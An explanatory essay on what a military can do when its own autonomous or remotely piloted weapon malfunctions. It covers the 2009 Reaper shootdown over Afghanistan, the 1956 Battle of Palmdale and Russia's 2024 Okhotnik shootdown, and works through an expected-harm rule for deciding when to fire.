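# Should a malfunctioning autonomous weapon be destroyed by its own side, and could doing so cause escalation?

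## What can go wrong with an autonomous weapon, and what its own side can do

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons. Here, a malfunction means that the weapon behaves in a way its operators did not intend, whatever the cause. Its own side can then wait, try to regain control, order a shutdown, rely on a built-in shutdown rule, or destroy the weapon with other forces. Destruction is the crudest option, but sometimes the only one left. It means firing live weapons, usually in a hurry, in view of people who may not know about the malfunction.

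In a hypothetical case, a state patrols a tense border with an armed drone that can stay up for many hours and attack any vehicle matching a stored description. One night the drone leaves its route and heads for the border, ten minutes away. The crew at the ground station order it back, but it keeps going. They have lost positive control, the ability to send a weapon commands that it then carries out. The radio or satellite connection may have dropped, a condition known as lost link, or the connection may be working but the onboard software isn't acting on the order. Meanwhile, an automated air-defence battery on the same side detects an unidentified aircraft on its radar. It sends a coded query through its identification friend or foe (IFF) system, the signals and procedures by which forces recognise their own side, and gets no answer.

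If the battery hits the drone, that is friendly fire, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces or equipment. The term applies whether the commander ordered the shot or the battery's software mistook the drone for an enemy. Radar crews across the border see an armed aircraft approaching and then, perhaps, a missile launch close behind it. They put their own defences on alert, the first state's sensors detect the alert, and its commanders react. This is a cascade, a chain in which the response to one malfunction triggers further responses by other machines or people. If a cascade intensifies a conflict without anyone meaning it to, the result is inadvertent escalation.

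### Four kinds of malfunction

In the mildest failure, the weapon keeps flying or driving without control. It has hurt nobody yet and will eventually run out of fuel, though possibly in another country's territory. Even so, it is a nuisance to its own side. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, Scharre (2016) compares it to a mad guard dog that no longer responds to commands. Troops have to work around it much as they would a minefield, but over a far larger area.

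A drone trespasses when it enters a place it must not be, such as a neighbour's airspace, an airliner's route, or the zone around a friendly air-defence battery that fires on aircraft it does not recognise. This can happen even when the drone is flying perfectly well and its weapons are safe. The harm depends largely on who is watching and what they expect. Commanders must act before the drone crosses the boundary, and they can work out fairly exactly when that will be. The US Air Force faced such a deadline in 2009, when it shot down one of its own armed Reaper drones.

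An autonomous weapon can also attack the wrong targets, and this is the one malfunction of the four in which a delay in responding can itself kill people. The Department of Defense calls it an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including civilian harm beyond what the law of war and their orders allow. For example, a drone might mistake a bus for a troop carrier. It can also happen when the sensors work correctly. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also counts harm at an unintended time or place as an accident, and lists a change of circumstances after launch among the causes of failure. A drone launched an hour before a ceasefire could attack exactly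 the vehicles its programmers described, but do so after the ceasefire had begun, which its commanders would badly want to prevent.

Finally, the weapon can come down intact where an enemy can take it. The landing kills nobody, but the enemy can study the weapon's sensors, codes, munitions and targeting software. Scharre points out that a weakness in one unit is probably present in every identical unit. An enemy that captures one drone may therefore learn how to mislead the rest. The case for destruction is simplest here, provided that an attack on the downed weapon would actually ruin the parts that matter.

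One drone can have several of these problems in one night. The drone in the border case first flies on without control, enters the neighbouring country's airspace after ten minutes, and may come down there. Shooting it down can also create a new problem, because if it falls across the border, its own side has stopped the flight but given the neighbour the wreckage.

### Why the cause stays unclear in the first minutes

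A broken antenna, an enemy jammer and an intruder who has locked the crew out can all look the same from the ground station, because in each case the drone does not act on its orders. The Department of Defense calls all of these "failure", along with coding errors, human error and spoofing, which means feeding a receiver false signals that it accepts as true. Its definition covers any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, so it includes cases where the drone is working properly. For example, a fault in the ground station may show the drone in the wrong place on the screen when it is exactly where it should be, and shooting it down would then destroy a working drone.

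Confusing the causes is dangerous because they call for different responses. If a part on board has failed, a backup channel may still reach the drone. Jamming covers a limited area, so a drone that keeps flying may leave it and start responding again, which is a reason to wait. If an intruder has taken over, waiting gives him more time in control, and he may have faked the position the drone reports. The political stakes also differ, since a commander who mistakes a faulty circuit board for a hijacking may wrongly blame a neighbouring country for a hostile act.

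A malfunction can look like an enemy attack. Scharre recounts how eight American F-22 fighters, on their first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. The crossing had triggered a software problem that testing had missed, but eight aircraft failing together would look to many officers like an attack.

More instruments do not guarantee a quicker answer either. UNIDIR notes that many components in complex systems share connections, and that when something breaks it is often unclear which component has failed. Scharre gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Within 13 seconds, several safety systems had acted and the operators had responded. But the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was wrongly closed, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that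 another had stuck open. In hindsight, some of their actions in the meantime were mistaken. A drone is simpler than a reactor, but its crew cannot inspect it in person, and in the border case they have ten minutes.

### Five responses

The five responses differ in what they need before they can work.

| Response | Time | Communications | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Enough margin before the weapon reaches anything it could harm | None with the weapon, though someone must keep tracking it | Good grounds to think it harmless for now |
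| Regain control | Often minutes, to try other channels and find the cause | A working path to the weapon, and reports back that the crew can trust | A rough idea of what has failed |
| Command shutdown | Seconds, once someone has decided | One path that still carries the order | That stopping here is safer than carrying on |
| Preset self-shutdown | None from the crew | None | Designers must have foreseen the situation, and the weapon must detect it correctly |
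| Destruction by other forces | Long enough to bring a shooter within range | None with the weapon; good ones between commander, trackers and shooter | The right target, a clear line of fire, and a safe place for debris to fall |

Waiting works if the weapon runs out of fuel before it reaches anything it could harm, so it is often a good choice over an empty sea. Regaining control is the best outcome because it preserves both the weapon and the evidence of what went wrong. However, trying to regain control is also the response most likely to use up the time needed for the others.

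The effect of a shutdown, whether triggered by command or by preset rule, depends on the machine. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault leads it to the least harmful state available. A safe state is one in which the machine can remain without endangering anyone. A ground robot can reach one easily by stopping and disarming. An aircraft in flight has no comparable state, because it falls if its engine is switched off. Some aircraft therefore carry a flight termination system, separate equipment that ends the flight on command or by a preset rule, but someone still has to consider what is below the aircraft.

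The Department of Defense expects its weapons to have both kinds of shutdown in some form. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a system's functions. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commanders intended must break it off or get further input from an operator. These requirements are sensible, but they work only if the weapon receives the order or knows the time and its own position. A drone that has accepted false navigation signals can leave the permitted area without triggering the rule, because its own data place it well inside. Even with a perfect link, operators may not be able to react in time. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, where giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel and a brake creates only an illusion of control.

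The pursuit of military advantage also works against these safeguards. UNIDIR observes that a commander who wants surprise may prefer radio silence to the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down. That choice rules out two of the five responses before launch.

One advantage of destroying a malfunctioning weapon from outside is that the method does not depend on the weapon's own equipment. A single power failure on board might disable the radio, the shutdown receiver and the navigation unit together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. A missile fired from a fighter would be unaffected. The advantage shrinks if the shooter relies on bad information from the same source. An air-defense battery that cannot tell the stray drone from a working one on the next patrol route may destroy the wrong aircraft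 and leave the stray one flying.

Destroying the drone also takes preparation. Suppose the drone is ten minutes from the frontier and a fighter on alert needs six minutes to get within range. The fighter must launch within four minutes, while the crew are still trying other frequencies, even though the decision to fire can wait until the drone has almost reached the frontier. The neighbour will then see two armed aircraft approaching instead of one.

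### Remotely piloted, automated and autonomous weapons

Most documented malfunctions involve weapons that do not choose their own targets as the border drone does, so their lessons may not all apply to it. UNIDIR places weapons on a spectrum. Remotely piloted weapons are at one end, where a person steers the vehicle from a distance and decides on each attack. Automated weapons, in the middle, follow fixed rules; an air-defence gun might fire at anything within set limits of speed and height. Autonomous weapons, at the far end, assess their surroundings and pick targets for themselves.

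The category of autonomous weapons has no sharp boundary. Under the American directive, an automated battery that selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can override it counts as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The boundary is unclear partly because, as Scharre explains, a machine's complexity and the degree of human supervision over it are separate matters. A landmine, for example, is one of the simplest weapons, yet nobody supervises it.

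Policy also draws some of the lines. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a specific tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the drones could search for them one by one. It is uncertain whether a human has still selected those targets under the Pentagon's directive, which was under review in July 2026. On Tan's reading, the directive does not currently authorise American forces to deploy any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no reports indicate that they have, although the department has never said so directly. If so, that helps explain why the evidence has to come mainly from elsewhere.

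Much of that evidence still applies, because the time a fighter needs to reach a drone, the difficulty of recognising it, the path of the debris and the alarm of a neighbour depend very little on who or what was choosing the targets. The harm that a malfunctioning weapon can do before anyone stops it depends on this more. Scharre calls this harm the weapon's damage potential, and says it depends on how dangerous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can go.

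Scharre illustrates the idea with weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to aim it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, a munition that circles over a wide area until it finds a radar and dives into it, can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had a flaw that made them mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the HARM would have little time or space in which to find a wrong target. The Harpy would have over thirty times as long, and its operators might be unable to call it back, but it could still destroy only one target. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. A drone that needed human approval for every shot could cover the same area with much less danger, since the human could refuse the next request.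 This comparison is based on the weapons' designs rather than accident records, and both drones were hypothetical when Scharre wrote. Still, it is hard to see how the order of danger could be different.

The old cases therefore don't fully apply to autonomous weapons. When a remotely piloted drone loses its link, it also loses the person who decides whom to attack, so waiting carries little risk. An autonomous weapon can still attack without a link. Losing contact may not indicate a fault either, because a weapon on a radio-silent mission is out of contact even when it works properly, and its own side could learn of a malfunction only after the weapon has struck something. Shooting at it could also be riskier. Scharre expects that armed forces may want autonomous drones able to defend themselves when an enemy jams their communications. If such a drone had a fault in the part that recognises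 friends, it might treat an approaching fighter from its own air force as an attacker.

People make different mistakes, and Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same one. Weapons running identical software can all make the same mistake, so a flaw in a whole fleet is another common-cause failure. Destroying the drone that strayed removes only one copy of the flaw. If twenty more of the same type are in the air, the commander also has to decide what to do about them, probably before anyone knows what the flaw is.

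## An armed Reaper drone shot down by the US Air Force in 2009

On 13 September 2009, an American fighter shot down an American drone over northern Afghanistan because its operators had lost control of it and it was about to leave the country. It was an MQ-9 Reaper, an aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan that carried Hellfire missiles and 500-pound bombs. A pilot at a base in the United States steered it by satellite, so it was remotely piloted rather than autonomous. But its commanders had to answer much the same questions as in the border case: how long to keep trying to regain control, where to shoot it down, and what would happen if they did nothing.

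### From the lost link to the mountainside

The fullest public account is in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan* (Chivers, Gall and colleagues, New York Times, July 2010), which draws on classified military reports released by WikiLeaks. The Reaper was on a combat mission over southern Afghanistan when it lost its satellite link. The pilot tried repeatedly to regain control but got no response.

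The Reaper should have been able to handle a lost link on its own. Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) describes the normal procedure for the Reaper and its smaller relative, the Predator. During a mission, the pilot keeps updating a flight pattern stored on board. If the link drops, which happened often, the drone circles in that pattern and waits for contact. If it remains out of contact for too long, it heads home, where it has a better chance of reconnecting.

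This Reaper kept flying towards Tajikistan instead of turning for home, so the procedure for a dropped link had failed as well as the link itself. Both failures could be explained by a fault in the onboard computer, or by a bad route stored before the link dropped, which the drone would then have followed. These explanations are guesses, because the Air Force did not name a cause at the time.

The published accounts don't say when the link dropped, but distance and speed give a rough estimate of how long the crew had to respond. Kandahar, the largest city in the south, is about 700 kilometres from Badakhshan, the north-eastern province under which the leaked report is filed. The Reaper cruises at about 300 kilometres an hour, according to StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2009), a column on a military news site. If the link dropped near Kandahar, the crew had more than two hours before the drone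 reached Badakhshan.

As a last resort, commanders sent an F-15E, a two-seat fighter, from Bagram Airfield. It caught up easily, since most fighters can fly five or six times as fast as a Reaper. Ground controllers picked an unpopulated area in the north. The fighter fired one Sidewinder, a short-range heat-seeking missile, which destroyed the Reaper's engine. The drone hit a mountainside at about 5:30 in the morning.

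### What the Air Force disclosed, and whether the link came back

The Air Force announced the loss the same day. U.S. Air Forces Central, which ran American air operations in the region, acknowledged in *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) that operators had lost positive control of the drone and that it was on course to leave Afghan airspace. The command said a manned aircraft had then taken "proactive measures" to bring it down. It knew of no civilian injuries or damage, and promised an investigation. It did not mention a missile, the type of fighter or Tajikistan.

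The Air Force's phrase "proactive measures to down the MQ-9" is coy but clear enough, so StrategyPage was unfair to complain three days later that the Air Force had at first concealed the shootdown. The spokesman, Captain Frank Hartnett, was also quite open when reporters called. He confirmed to Harwood (2009), in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, that an F-15E had fired a single Sidewinder at the drone, and said this was the first Reaper to crash because of a loss of control. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* quotes him as saying that the order to fire came only "after exhausting all options" for regaining control.

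Chivers and colleagues write that, according to the leaked reports, the satellite link came back after the missile had destroyed the engine. The controllers could no longer save the aircraft, but they could steer it again, and they deliberately flew it into the mountain.

This is physically plausible, because an aircraft without an engine can still glide for some distance. The hit may have tilted the drone's antenna towards the satellite, or restarted its electronics by forcing them onto backup power. It may also have been a coincidence.

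However, there is little evidence that the link returned. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) repeats the story but credits the New York Times, so it is not independent evidence. The reading guide to WikiLeaks' *Afghan War Diary* warns that the logs are terse, that units tended to gloss over awkward events, and that a missing detail can change the meaning of an entry. Still, this detail seems unlikely to have been invented, since it raises the question of whether the shot was necessary. It is also consistent with the first announcement that the drone hit a mountain, since the drone could have been steered there.

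The promised investigation could have settled the matter, but Drone Wars UK's *Drone crash database*, kept by a British campaign group, cites only a press report for this crash, though it cites Air Force investigations for many others. The link probably did return, but this is unconfirmed. Waiting a few more minutes might have saved the aircraft if the timing was a coincidence, but would have achieved nothing if the missile itself restored the link, and the commanders could not have known which was true before they fired.

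### Why destruction was a reasonable choice

The circumstances were about as favourable as they could be. The Americans knew the aircraft was theirs, so they did not have to rely on a coded query and reply to identify it. It had no crew aboard, and the controllers had time to choose an empty area to shoot it down over.

Few commanders have such a safe place to bring a drone down. Drone Wars UK lists a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2 that was shot down in May 2023 after its operators lost control. It was over Kyiv, so the debris could fall on the city. In November 2025, an American Reaper lost contact with its ground station near Maldo Island in South Korea. According to Militarnyi's *Unknown UAV Crashes in Afghanistan, Likely MQ-9 Reaper*, US personnel failed to restore control and deliberately destroyed it over the sea to keep it from crashing on a populated area.

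The 2009 case was urgent because the drone was approaching a border. An armed American aircraft that nobody was steering would have entered a country that had not consented to its entry, and might have come down there largely intact. The crew could not prevent this from the ground station. Popular Science notes that the Reaper had a command to wipe its data, but the command needed the link that had failed, and these drones had no self-destruct mechanism.

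The best argument against shooting is that stray drones often hurt nobody. Christian Fighter Pilot's *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a blog post, suggests that the Reaper would probably have flown straight on until it ran out of fuel. Other cases bear this out:

- In April 2009 a Predator with one Hellfire missile lost contact, did not return to base and crashed by itself. Its own side recovered the wreckage the next day, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009).
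- Another Predator lost its link three weeks later. Searchers never found it, and the Air Force simply presumed that it had crashed, as the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) explains.
- In January 2017 an Army Shadow drone escaped from a training exercise in Arizona. Fortune (2017) gives its normal range as 77 miles, but it flew about 600 miles and ended up in a tree in Colorado, where a hiker found it ten days later.

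These cases show that a runaway drone is not necessarily dangerous, but also that its owners may have little idea where it will stop. That uncertainty matters more when the drone is an hour from a foreign border than when it is in Arizona.

Shooting the Reaper down lost the Air Force a $13 million aircraft and left the wreck on a mountain in a country at war. Chivers and colleagues mention that American troops sometimes had to make risky trips to crashed drones before the Taliban could take the weapons. Shooting a drone down does not always destroy the parts an enemy could use, as Russia found with its Okhotnik drone in 2024. Still, a wreck in Afghanistan was easier to deal with than one in Tajikistan would have been.

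### A rule for when to shoot

The case suggests that commanders should destroy the weapon if the expected harm of letting it continue exceeds the expected harm of destroying it, but should hold fire as long as they may regain control and can still shoot it down in a safe place later. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.

The second part follows from a short calculation. Let D be the expected harm of destroying the weapon, including the loss of the weapon itself. Let q be the chance that the crew regain control in the next ten minutes, and c the expected harm that the weapon does during those ten minutes. Shooting now costs D. Waiting ten minutes and then shooting costs c, plus D multiplied by the chance that control has not returned:

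c + (1 − q) × D

Waiting is therefore better than shooting immediately if c, the harm that the weapon may do in the meantime, is smaller than q × D, the chance of recovery times the loss from shooting it down. This assumes that D stays the same, which is true only while the ground ahead is as safe to crash on as the ground below.

This illustration uses the Reaper's real price and cruising speed, but every other number is invented. Harm is measured in millions of dollars. The drone is 300 kilometres, or 60 minutes, from the border. It flies over empty mountains for the first 40 minutes and over villages after that.

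- Shooting it down over the mountains costs 14: the drone itself (13) and a small risk from debris (1).
- Shooting it down over the villages costs 70, because the debris may kill people.
- Letting it cross the border costs 60: the drone (13), the secrets aboard (7), and a 2% chance of a crisis costing 2,000 (40).
- In every ten minutes, the crew have a 10% chance of regaining control. Recovery costs nothing.
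- The drone does no harm on the way, so c is zero.

If the commander shoots at once, the loss is 14. If he never shoots, the crew get six chances to regain control. There is a 53% chance that all six fail, so the expected loss is 53% of 60, or about 32. A commander who compares only these two numbers will shoot at once.

If he lets the crew try until minute 40 and shoots only if they fail, there is a 34% chance that he won't have to shoot. Waiting lowers the expected cost from $14 million to $9.2 million, a saving of almost $5 million.

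The better choice changes abruptly after minute 40. Shooting the drone down over the villages carries a loss of 70, compared with about 49 for letting it go, given two more chances to regain control. The commander should now hold his fire, although shooting made sense earlier and the drone is just as likely to cause a crisis as before.

Even so, he shouldn't plan to fire at exactly minute 40, because missiles can miss, though a single Sidewinder was enough in 2009. Suppose only four in five shots succeed and a second attempt takes another ten minutes, during which the crew keep trying to regain control.

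| First shot at | Expected cost if every shot succeeds | Expected cost if four in five succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Minute 20 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Minute 30 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| Minute 40 | 9.2 | 13.7 |

The commander should fire the first shot at minute 30, because the missile could miss, and a miss at minute 40 leaves no safe second chance. He should use every safe minute only if the missile is certain to hit. He also needs some empty ground beyond the point of impact. If the leaked account is right, the Reaper stayed in the air long enough after the hit for its controllers to steer it into a mountainside, and without a link it could have glided somewhere else.

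Shooting is not always the better choice under this rule. If there were no border ahead and nothing secret aboard, the only thing lost by letting the drone go would be the drone itself. At minute 40, the expected loss would be 14 for shooting and about 10.5 for doing nothing, so the commander should do nothing.

The exact figures in this calculation are worthless, because nobody can put a number on a dead villager or a border crisis. But whatever numbers are used, waiting is valuable at first and becomes dangerous when the drone runs out of ground where it can be brought down safely. A commander can apply this without any arithmetic by marking the last safe stretch on a map and having the fighter in position before the drone gets there.

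### What the commanders knew, and what they would lack with an autonomous weapon

In 2009 the commanders had most of the information the rule requires. They knew the drone's price, its weapons and the ground beneath it, and because it kept flying towards the border, they could predict when it would cross. They could also assume that c was close to zero, since the pilot who fired the drone's weapons had lost control of it. That assumption would have been wrong if an intruder had taken control, but none of the accounts of the incident suggests this happened.

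They knew much less about q, the chance of regaining control. Lost links were common and most presumably ended well, but this drone had already failed to follow the procedure that normally brought such aircraft back. Past accidents are a poor guide to q because a drone that loses contact for an hour and then returns gets no accident report, so the published cases make recovery look rarer than it is. The two Predators lost in the spring of 2009 never came back under control. Neither did one that lost its link in September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reports that its location was still unknown more than a year later.

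The commanders also had to judge how Tajikistan would react if the drone crossed its border. Tajikistan was not at war with the United States, and a stray drone might have led to nothing worse than a diplomatic complaint. The commanders did not need a precise estimate, because shooting the drone down over empty mountains carried little risk.

With an autonomous weapon, c is the biggest problem. In the illustration, q × D is 10% of 14, or 1.4. Suppose the drone can choose its own targets and a mistaken attack would do harm worth 200. Waiting ten minutes then makes sense only if the chance of such an attack in that time is below 0.7%. At 1%, the commander should shoot at once, even though the border, the mountains and the chance of recovery are the same. Nobody can tell 0.7% from 1% in a weapon whose software has just misbehaved for unknown reasons. A commander who believes the weapon may attack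 will therefore have to shoot early or accept a risk he cannot measure.

The deadline would also be less certain. A weapon searching for targets may circle, turn back or speed up, so its commanders could not predict when it would reach the border just by dividing the distance by its speed. To be safe, they would have to fire earlier, which would give the crew less time to regain control.

Restoring the link would help less with an autonomous weapon. If the Reaper's link came back, the pilot could steer it again at once. An autonomous weapon might receive an order and still act on its own faulty assessment of the situation, so the crew would have to check that it was obeying before anyone called off the fighter.

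But some of the missing information could raise D, which would be a reason to wait. If the weapon is only keeping radio silence, shooting it down ruins a working mission. If it might defend itself against the fighter, as Scharre fears, shooting at it puts two airmen at risk. So the commander of an autonomous weapon may have stronger reasons than the Reaper's commanders had both to shoot early and to hold fire, and less information for choosing between them.

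Designers can remove part of this dilemma by making the weapon reliably disarm itself when the link drops. This brings c back towards zero and gives commanders the time that the Reaper's commanders had, but it also means an enemy could disarm the weapon by jamming the link.

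## Shootdowns that did not achieve their aim: Palmdale in 1956 and the Okhotnik in 2024

The US Air Force stopped the Reaper in 2009 with one missile, but on 16 August 1956 two of its interceptors fired 208 rockets at a runaway drone over Southern California and failed to bring it down. The rockets did far more damage than the drone. In October 2024, a Russian fighter shot down a stray Russian drone, but the wreckage fell where Ukrainian forces could collect it. There is no sign that either drone was choosing its own targets, but an autonomous weapon would have posed much the same problems, because they came from the shooters' equipment and from where the rockets and wreckage fell.

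### Palmdale: 208 rockets at an unarmed drone

The drone was an unarmed F6F-5K Hellcat, a Second World War fighter that the US Navy had fitted with radio control and used as a missile target. According to *The Battle of Palmdale*, by the X-Hunters, a team that searches for old crash sites, the drone took off from Point Mugu on the Californian coast at 11:34 a.m. and soon stopped responding to commands. It was heading out over open ocean, but then turned south-east towards Los Angeles. Experts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'* thought that either the ground transmitter or the drone's receiver had failed.

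The Navy had launched over a thousand drones in ten years without such an emergency, but it had prepared for one. Pageant's magazine story *The Battle of Palmdale* (1957) describes an armed control aircraft that accompanied the Hellcat drone. The aircraft was barely faster than the drone, and its pilot had instructions to fire only over water. He fired all his machine-gun ammunition as the drone turned back towards the shore, but missed.

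The Navy then called the Air Force, which sent two F-89D Scorpions, two-seat jet interceptors. The Scorpion had no guns. It carried 104 unguided rockets in wingtip pods, meant for firing in large numbers at formations of Soviet bombers, and an automatic fire-control system that used radar to time the shot. The system had one mode for level flight and another for turns. Because the drone was turning almost continuously, the crews chose the turning mode, and the rockets repeatedly failed to fire. There are two explanations for this, and both may be true. The X-Hunters put the failure down to a design fault that came to light later. According to Pageant, the system could not calculate properly for a target flying at perhaps 180 miles an hour, because it was designed for use against jet bombers.

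The crews gave up on the automatic system and fired by hand, but they had no gun sights. These had been removed from the Scorpions a month earlier because the automatic system seemed to make them unnecessary. Each crew fired salvos of 42, 32 and 30 rockets, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday*, which reproduces a local newspaper's history of the day. The pilots claimed one hit and one possible hit. The Air Force suggested that these rockets had been fired too close to the drone to arm in time. The X-Hunters count no hits. The Hellcat flew on until it ran out of fuel, nearly two and a half hours after take-off, and came down in the desert east of Palmdale.

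The rockets started three large fires. One burned 150 acres north of Castaic, and another burned 100 acres around an oilfield in Placerita Canyon. The largest burned 350 acres of brush near Mount Gleason. The Placerita fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. The last salvo landed on and around Palmdale, where a fragment flew through Edna Carlson's front window, bounced off the ceiling, went through a wall and ended up in a kitchen cupboard. Another rocket exploded in front of a car driven by 17-year-old Larry Kempton and made 17 holes in it.

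| | The rockets | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| Land burned | About 600 acres in the three largest fires | Little or none; accounts disagree on whether the wreck caught fire |
| Property | Homes, vehicles and oil installations | Three power lines |
| Left on the ground | At least 13 unexploded rockets | Scattered debris in open desert |
| People hurt | None | None |

Pageant gives a lower total for the fires, 435 acres of watershed, but that is still far more than the drone burned. Five hundred firefighters took two days to control the fires. A day after the shooting, searchers had accounted for only 28 of the 208 rockets, and sheriffs were warning parents to keep their children at home. The rockets were supposed to disarm themselves as they slowed down after a miss, but many evidently did not.

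### Whether the Air Force should have fired

In 1956, the Navy could not rule out the drone crashing into a home or business in Los Angeles, as Peter Merlin, one of the X-Hunters, points out in the Naval Institute's account. It would be unfair to call the decision to shoot a mistake just because the drone happened to run out of fuel over the desert and come down harmlessly.

But the case for shooting got weaker during the chase. According to Pageant, once the drone had drifted over almost empty country, the crews could either fire while the land below looked safe or let the drone run out of fuel and hope that it did not turn back. The X-Hunters say it turned towards Los Angeles again shortly before the first salvo, so that salvo is fairly easy to defend. The last salvo is harder to defend, because by then the crews had fired 148 rockets without effect and knew that they had no sights. The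 drone was approaching a small town, and the 60 rockets they had left were more dangerous to its residents than one falling aircraft. Pageant says, however, that the crews didn't know about the fires 30,000 feet below.

The decision rule drawn from the 2009 Reaper must therefore include the harm done by every missed shot in the expected harm of shooting. Guided missiles need far fewer shots than the Scorpions' rockets, but a missile that misses also comes down somewhere. The chance of a miss is also hard to estimate in advance, because air forces equip their interceptors for the enemies they expect, and a malfunctioning drone of their own may fly more slowly or turn more often than any of these. A commander could have learned little from the Scorpion's record against bombers about its chances against a circling Hellcat.

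### The Okhotnik: what the video and wreckage show

The S-70 Okhotnik ("Hunter") is a Russian stealth drone the size of a fighter jet. It weighs more than 20 tonnes and its development began in 2012, according to the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine*. On 5 October 2024, people filmed one coming down over Kostiantynivka, a Ukrainian-held town in the Donetsk region. The video shows two vapour trails, a fast object leaving one of them and crossing to the other, and an orange flash.

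ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* reported Ukraine's initial claim that its forces had shot down a Russian fighter. The debris soon showed that the aircraft was an S-70 Okhotnik drone. TWZ's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* (2024), published by a military news site the same day, calls the identification undeniable and describes another jet firing from close range before the broken drone fell.

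The type of fighter is less certain. Most reports name the Su-57, Russia's most modern fighter, which had flown with the Okhotnik in trials. But Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, notes that the video does not allow a positive identification.

Photographs of the crash site also show the nose of a glide bomb, an unpowered guided bomb with wings. TWZ's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Drone Was Armed When Shot Down By Friendly Fighter* (2024) finds it unlikely that the Russians dropped the bomb on the wreck afterwards. The drone was therefore almost certainly armed and probably on some kind of combat trial.

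### What is only inferred

Neither government officially explained the shootdown. Russian news channels quoted unnamed defence officials as saying that the drone had malfunctioned on a test flight and that its fighter escort had shot it down for safety reasons. British military intelligence also thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone, according to Forces News' *Russia shooting down its own drone an expensive and embarrassing failure*. This is the best explanation available, because there is no apparent reason to shoot down such a valuable prototype if it was working.

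The cause of the failure is much less clear. Analysts consulted by the BBC thought Ukrainian jamming might have broken the link, which is plausible so close to the front, but they offered no direct evidence. An onboard fault would explain the flight equally well. Fighterbomber, a Russian blogger with good connections in the air force, wrote that he hoped something had failed and that the enemy had not taken over the drone, so even well-informed Russians apparently could not rule out a takeover.

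The most detailed account is also the weakest, because it relies on intercepted radio traffic that nobody has published. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's S-70 Okhotnik crash casts doubt on Russian claims* repeats the account, which originally came from the website Defence Blog. In it, panicking ground commanders suggested that the fighter pilot push the drone off course with his wing before they settled on a missile.

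The motive is an inference too. Most analysts assume that Russia wanted to keep the drone out of Ukrainian hands. Safety is a less convincing motive because the drone came down over a Ukrainian town, although an armed drone out of control might also have turned back towards Russian troops. Less than three weeks later, Black, Kennedy and Lucas (2024) stated as fact in *Putin's Drone Strategy Shows the Cracks in Russia's War Machine* that the drone had flown "uncontrolled" into Ukrainian territory. They are probably right, but the public evidence was still circumstantial.

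### What Ukraine recovered and learned

If the aim was to prevent capture, Russia fired too late. Militarnyi's *Downed S-70 Okhotnik UCAV was involved in bombing raids* puts the crash site 15 to 20 kilometres beyond the front line. At an assumed speed of 800 kilometres an hour, a drone flying straight would cover 20 kilometres in 90 seconds. Had Russia fired that much earlier, the wreckage might have landed among Russian soldiers. British intelligence believed that the Russians had waited until the last moment. The BBC suggests that the fighter's pilot may have been trying to restore contact with the drone, which would have been a good reason to wait.

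The late shot also put the fighter at risk, because the pilot had followed the drone into airspace that Ukrainian air defences covered heavily. If they had hit the fighter, Russia would have lost the pilot and possibly given Ukraine the wreck of an even more valuable aircraft.

The drone fell in a residential area and set a house on fire. The head of the town's administration, quoted in Hromadske's *Ukrainian troops shoot down a Russian plane*, said debris had damaged several houses but hurt nobody. The Kyiv Post reports that the fire ruined much of the wreckage but one wing survived almost intact. Ukrainian forces removed the wing within hours. TWZ later mentioned unconfirmed reports that Russia had fired an Iskander ballistic missile at the crash site. If so, the missile probably came too late to destroy the wing, and it endangered the same neighbourhood again.

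The following month, Ukraine's military intelligence service published a list of 30 Western-made components from the drone, including parts from Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Infineon. Ukrinform's *Western components found in Russia's latest Okhotnik drone* (2024) also reports the agency's estimate that Russia had built four prototypes at about $15 million each. The list was useful for enforcing sanctions, but TWZ's *Russia's S-70 Hunter Flying Wing Drone Downed In Ukraine* points out that it revealed no new technology.

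Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an aviation expert in Kyiv, told the BBC that pictures of the wreck were enough to show the limits of the drone's stealth, since radar could pick up its round engine nozzle and many rivets. He also hoped the wreckage would show whether the Okhotnik had its own radars for finding targets or struck coordinates stored before the flight. That would be important evidence of whether it was designed as an autonomous weapon, but the published list of parts is not enough to determine how it found its targets.

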